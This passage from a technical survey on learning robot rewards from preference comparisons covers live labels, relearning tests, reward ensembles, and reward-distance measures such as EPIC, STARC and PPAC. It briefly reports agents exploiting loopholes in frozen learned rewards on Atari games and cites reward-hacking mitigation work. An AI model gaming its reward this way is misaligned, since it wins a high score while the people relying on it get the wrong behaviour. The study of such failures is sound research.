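PBRR worked about as well with a randomly initialised comparison policy as with a good one, probably because a random policy still visits situations that the trained policy avoids. The hand-written reward matters much more. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues replaced it with a random network on the tomato task, PBRR no longer reached near-optimal performance. PBRR also did worse when they doubled the noise in the labels, so that a pair previously judged correctly 90% of the time was judged correctly 75% of the time. The repaired rewards could also train new policies, but on the insulin task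 performance deteriorated when training ran much longer than it had during the repair.

For robot control, PBRR would suit someone who already has a rough reward, such as the ten-term formula for the Go2. PBRR can't show that comparisons could replace that formula, because it gets most of the reward from the formula.

### Why live training often comes close anyway

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues nearly matched the results of training on the true reward in Reacher with 700 labels. Tien and colleagues used about 75 times as many. The most important difference is probably when the labels were collected. Christiano and colleagues kept collecting them while the policy trained, and their policies did poorly when they collected all the labels at the start.

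The two-action example shows how later labels help. Once the policy always picks the bad action, new recordings all show that action. If they make up half the data, the reward model's average error rises from 0.01 to about 5, and correcting it would greatly reduce the loss in the next round of fitting. The unsafe datasets that Fluri and colleagues describe stay fixed while the policy trains, so their proofs don't rule out this kind of recovery.

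Live labels do not fully solve the problem, however. In each of 50 rounds of a preliminary test, Tien and colleagues recorded the latest policy ten times, compared those recordings with one another and with the original ones, and updated the reward model and the policy. By the end, the reward model's test error was very low, but the policy was still poor.

They don't explain why this failed when the 2017 method worked. It may have failed because their policy had already trained fully on a wrong reward before the first correction, whereas Christiano and colleagues began correcting an untrained policy. The labels may also have contributed, because they covered whole recordings instead of the 1.5-second clips used in 2017. A label against a recording of a spinning arm does not show that the spinning was at fault. Training the 2017 system on whole recordings, with everything else unchanged, would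 test the second explanation.

Live labels can also miss good behaviour that the policy never tries. On the tomato task, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested a method that had worked well on robot arms, in which only the current policy's behaviour is labelled. The policy headed for the sprinkler and passed three tomatoes on the way. The reward model trained on these labels rewarded those three, which kept the policy in that part of the grid, so the policy never learned about the others.

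Walking and running tasks probably have much less of this problem because their rewards are simple. HalfCheetah was the only task where a large fixed set of labels produced a roughly correct reward, and Hopper and Walker also mainly reward forward speed and staying upright. Nearly matching the benchmark's own reward on these robots is therefore weak evidence about tasks like feeding or scratching.

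The near-matches on fixed recordings have a different explanation. Offline algorithms discourage a policy from straying far from the recorded behaviour. Tien and colleagues used fixed labels but let the policy explore freely, so it had neither that protection nor correction from new labels. The same was true of the crowd-trained walkers once labelling stopped, and of the Reacher policies that Muslimani, Du and colleagues trained on fixed human ratings, which also did badly.

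## Whether the learned reward can train a new policy

A policy trained with live labels learns from a series of reward models, so its good behaviour does not show that the last model alone could train a new policy.

For example, a walking robot may learn to stand while the reward model is being trained on comparisons between fallen and upright robots. Much later, nearly all the new comparisons are between two decent strides. The refitted model can rank those strides but may score a fallen robot almost at random. This does little harm to the trained policy, which rarely falls, but it could mislead a new policy, which falls constantly.

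Relearning tests whether a learned reward can train a new policy. Researchers freeze the final reward model, train a randomly initialised policy on it and score that policy with the benchmark's hidden reward. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) argue in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* that a method that fails this test has learned a policy, using the reward model as a training aid, but has not really learned a reward. The failure matters to anyone who wants to reuse the reward, perhaps with a better algorithm or a larger network, but not to someone who needs only one working robot and can keep the policy and discard the reward model.

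### Longer training, better policies, worse rewards

McKinney and colleagues tested relearning on HalfCheetah. Each run used 2,000 programmed comparisons of 50-step clips, spread evenly over 50 rounds. The researchers varied only how long the policy trained between rounds, from about 20,000 to 160,000 steps, for a total of 1 million to 8 million steps. For each training length, they learned ten rewards and trained five new policies on each. The original and new policies both used SAC with the same settings.

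With more training, the original policies earned higher returns under the true reward, but new policies trained on the learned reward earned lower ones. The results are given only as learning curves, so the size of the drop is uncertain. The drop is still a problem for the usual way of reporting results, because a researcher who looked only at the original policies would choose the setting with the least reusable reward.

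Every run used the same number of labels, so what the labelled clips showed probably explains the difference. In an example run with 8 million steps, most clips showed good running, while in one with 1 million steps they covered bad, middling and good behaviour more evenly. McKinney and colleagues suggest that the reward model from the 8-million-step run overfitted to good running and learned too little about how a clumsy cheetah improves, which a new policy needs first.

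McKinney and colleagues did not test this explanation separately. One test would be to keep the 8 million steps but move more of the comparisons to the start of training. Christiano and colleagues took a quarter of their comparisons from an untrained policy, which may have made their final reward models better at scoring bad behaviour. PEBBLE also begins with varied exploration, a stage that McKinney and colleagues left out of their otherwise similar method. The HalfCheetah result may therefore overstate how badly PEBBLE or Christiano and colleagues' method would do at relearning.

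### Two rooms and five reward models

A second experiment shows a relearning failure in a setting simple enough to inspect. A wall with a narrow gap divides a 20-by-20 grid into an inside room and an outside room. The agent earns reward for staying inside. The original policy soon stays inside, so few labelled clips show the outside room.

A neural network still gives every outside square a reward, and some of these estimates are too high. If one exceeds the reward for staying inside, the best policy under the learned reward is to go to that square and stay there. McKinney and colleagues computed the new policies directly from the learned rewards, so poor exploration can't explain the failures. With a single reward model, some new policies did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse and earned almost no reward.

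With the average of five reward models, every new policy did at least as well as its original. Suppose an inside square is worth 10 and the five models give an outside square 12, 3, −1, 4 and 2. An agent using only the first model would go outside, but the average is 4, so an agent using the average stays inside. Averaging works because the models have different errors where they have no data. It would not help if they all had the same error, such as the bonus for joint speed on Reacher, which came from the recordings.

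The ensemble hardly changed the original policies' returns, so the usual evaluation would not have shown its main benefit. The HalfCheetah experiment used a single reward network, and it remains unclear whether an ensemble would have prevented the failures there.

More training does not always damage the reward. On a smaller grid with one goal square, McKinney and colleagues found that new policies did slightly better than the originals, and that training the original policy for longer did not make the new ones worse.

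### Few other studies run the test

Before the HalfCheetah experiment, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, trained agents on nine games with demonstrations and up to 6,800 comparisons. They then froze the reward model from the best run on each game and trained a new agent on it.

The new agent did not do significantly better than the original training method on any game, even though a finished reward model should make learning easier because it no longer changes. The agent did much worse on Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the learned reward rose during training while the real score collapsed, because the agent had found loopholes in the learned reward. Ibarz and colleagues saw lasting exploitation only when the reward model was frozen, not when new labels kept arriving during training.

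Relearning tests are still rare in papers from 2025 and 2026. The clearest is by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, who cite the HalfCheetah result as their reason for retraining policies on their repaired rewards. The new policies came close to the best possible performance on three of the four tasks. Longer training improved the pandemic policy but spoiled the insulin one, so the researchers advise training for the same number of steps as during the repair. This advice is useful, but it means the reward is reliable only for a particular amount of training.

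In a related test, *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) freezes a reward model early and continues to train the policy on it. The policy matched one trained on the true objective in five of seven tasks, including Reacher, Ant and HalfCheetah, but failed badly in another. In the robot tasks, the reward model was frozen at the end of random exploration, so its training data contained no skilled behaviour. The good result on HalfCheetah fits the idea that varied data matters more than data from a good policy, although this reward model did not learn from human comparisons.

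Hwang and colleagues tested whether a reward can transfer to a new task. They learned rewards from three robot-arm tasks and used them to score recordings of a fourth, picking up and placing an object. Policies trained on scores from ReCouPLe's rewards did better than those trained on scores from the standard rewards. The new task makes this test harder than relearning, but learning from recordings makes it easier because the policy has less chance to find loopholes in the reward.

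None of these experiments trained a walking robot on people's comparisons, froze the learned reward and then trained a second robot on it. The reward models from the crowd study would suit such a test well because the researchers already have a programmed labeller's rewards for the same three tasks.

### Comparing two rewards directly

A learned reward can be wrong even if a new policy trained on it performs well. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) describes a user who prefers state A to B and B to C. If the learned reward ranks them A, C, B, every agent trained on it still goes to A. The mistake appears only when A is out of reach and the agent goes to C, the user's last choice, instead of B. If a new policy performs badly, the reward may still be right and the training unlucky.

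A direct comparison of the learned and true rewards avoids both problems, but simple subtraction won't do, because scaling and potential-based shaping change a reward's values without changing the best policies. EPIC, the distance that Tien and colleagues used, first removes the shaping:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

The capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random. If shaping raises the potential of state $s$ by 1, the reward for every move out of $s$ falls by 1. The average reward for leaving $s$ also falls by 1, and the formula subtracts that average, so the two changes cancel. The other terms cancel the effect of shaping on the state the robot enters, as well as constant shifts in the reward.

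EPIC then takes the correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of moves, which removes differences in scale, and turns it into a distance:

$$D = \sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$$

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for opposites.

Gleave and colleagues tested whether learned rewards can train a new policy in a maze where a simulated ball must get round a wall to a goal. They learned one reward from programmed comparisons and two from expert demonstrations, using a method that trains a policy alongside the reward. The returns below are calculated with the true reward and averaged over nine runs. Values closer to zero are better.

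| Reward | EPIC distance from the true reward | Original policy | New policy | New policy, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | – | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.07 | – | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states only | 0.57 | −5.43 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states and actions | 0.78 | −5.05 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

Policies trained alongside the demonstration-based rewards performed about as well as a policy trained on the true reward, but new policies trained on the same rewards failed. This problem was detectable with EPIC, which doesn't require training a policy. The reward learned from comparisons worked well even after the maze wall moved, which is encouraging, though reaching a fixed goal in a maze is much simpler than walking.

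#### What EPIC can miss

The distance between two rewards can miss a serious fault if it is measured on the wrong moves. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage that equals the true one except near a spot behind the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. On moves from a random policy, which rarely gets that far, Mirage's distance from the true reward was only 0.02, less than that of the reward learned from comparisons. But a policy trained on Mirage had a return of −30.4. Measured on a mix of random and expert moves, which covered the spot, the distance rose to 0.40.

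EPIC measures the distance between reward functions over a broad range of moves, including some that are physically impossible. It draws the states before and after a move independently, so it can pair a robot lying down with the same robot in mid-stride a moment later. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that a learned reward has not been trained on such moves and may give them inaccurate values. Those errors would then count toward the distance, even though they could never affect a real robot.

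A larger EPIC distance from the true reward also does not always mean worse policies. On the small grid, extra training did not hurt relearning even though this distance grew after 400,000 steps.

#### STARC

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, propose a family of distances that take account of how the environment works. One version replaces each reward with

$$c(R)(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[R(s,a,s') - V^\pi(s) + \gamma V^\pi(s')\big]$$

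where $V^\pi$ is the return that a fixed policy $\pi$, such as a random one, would collect under $R$. The result is the advantage of each action over what $\pi$ would normally do. It removes shaping, and because it averages over the next state, it also removes changes that only move reward between an action's chance outcomes. The method then scales both results to the same size and measures how far apart they are.

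For environments with finitely many states and actions, Skalse and colleagues prove that the STARC distance between two rewards is 0 exactly when they rank all policies in the same order. A small distance limits how much return a policy can lose by following the wrong reward, and a large one guarantees that some choice between policies would lose a lot. EPIC offers neither guarantee when the loss is measured against the range of returns available. Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the STARC distance correlated with the return lost at 0.856, compared with 0.778 for EPIC.

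This precision applies to one environment at a time. For the jumping robot described earlier, STARC treats the two rewards as equivalent, although the difference between them matters on a floor where landing is easier. Researchers who know the new floor can recalculate STARC for it. When nobody knows where the robot will be used, EPIC is better because it usually counts the difference from the start.

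On real benchmarks, STARC must use samples and an estimated $V^\pi$, and the distances it estimates can be inaccurate. On Reacher, adding random shaping to the true reward should have left the distance at 0, but the estimate was 0.90. The distance between the true reward and its opposite should have been 2, but the estimate was 1.71. STARC still ranked the five test rewards in the expected order, so it may be more useful for ranking several reward models than for judging a single one.

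### Judging a reward without knowing the true one

EPIC and STARC need the true reward, so they suit benchmarks but can't check a reward learned for a task like the backflip, which has no true reward. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient needs only a person's preferences, but it counts how many pairs the learned reward and the person rank the same way, so a mediocre reward can score well by getting all the easy pairs right.

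Wang, Ou and colleagues, in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, a paper from the 2026 AAAI conference, try to get a finer measure from the same kind of data. Their Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient (PPAC) works as follows:

1. A first policy imitates the rejected recordings.
2. A Q-function learns from the preferred recordings how good each action is for an expert.
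3. The policy moves towards the expert in small steps, which produces a series of policies that should improve each time.
4. The candidate reward scores recordings of every policy in the series, and PPAC measures how well its ranking matches the order in which the policies were made.

The third step multiplies each action's probability by $\exp(\hat A/\alpha)$, where $\hat A$ is the action's advantage according to the expert's Q-function. If $\alpha = 1$ and one of two equally likely actions has an advantage 1 higher than the other, its probability rises to 73% after one update and 88% after two. The last step measures the match with a rank correlation. A reward that swaps the best two of five policies but ranks the rest correctly gets a correlation of 0.9.

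PPAC does not change when a reward is shaped, scaled or shifted by a constant. Wang and colleagues tested PPAC on HalfCheetah with five rewards of known design, two of which added a bonus for keeping the body at a certain height.

| Candidate reward | STARC distance | Trajectory Alignment Coefficient | PPAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| True reward with shaping | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
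| Small height bonus | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Large height bonus | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| Random | 1.89 | −1.00 | −0.93 |

PPAC separated the rewards best. The estimated STARC distance was wrongly larger between the shaped reward and the true reward than between the reward with a small height bonus and the true reward. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient did not distinguish the first four rewards, partly because every pair consisted of an expert and a half-trained policy.

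That choice of data also favours PPAC, which assumes that all the preferred recordings come from an expert who is optimal under the true reward. In ordinary preference learning, the preferred clip is often just the better of two poor attempts, and a Q-function fitted to such clips would not describe an expert. PPAC also requires the two recordings in each pair to start from the same state. Even when these conditions hold, a high score is evidence for the reward only in situations that the recordings cover, as Wang and colleagues note. PPAC could therefore fail to detect a reward for spinning the Reacher arm, just as test labels did.

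### Looking inside the reward model

Researchers can also examine how much each part of an input affects a reward model's output. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) did this with saliency maps in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, then tested their guesses with inputs they made by hand. They fitted their reward models to the true reward itself, which is easier than learning from comparisons.

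In one grid, an agent earns 1 for reaching a goal block in either of two corners. The agent covers the block when it arrives, so the block disappears from the image. The saliency map suggested that the reward model had learned to reward images with no goal block. The researchers confirmed this by deleting the block from an image in which the agent was somewhere else, and the model gave a reward close to 1.

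A policy trained on this wrong reward still did almost as well as one trained on the true reward, even in a new grid with a goal in both corners. With two goals, at least one is always visible. The model's outputs changed completely in this grid, but they were still higher when the agent covered a goal. The reward would fail if the grid contained an object that removed the goals, because the agent would head for that object.

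The reward model for the Atari game Seaquest relied mostly on the score display. When Michaud and colleagues hid the score, the model's output became much noisier, but a policy trained on this noisier reward still returned 540, compared with 934 for a policy trained on the true reward. Saliency maps can reveal a dependence like this but can't show how much it matters to a policy, because the size of a change in reward doesn't determine its effect on behavior. Multiplying every reward by ten leaves the best policy unchanged, while a tiny change that swaps the ranking of the two best states can send the agent to the wrong one.

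Handmade inputs could be especially useful for robots, because a robot's state is a list of angles and speeds that is easy to edit. For example, setting the joint speed to 100 in a single Reacher state would have revealed the learned reward's bonus for spinning before anyone trained a policy on that reward.
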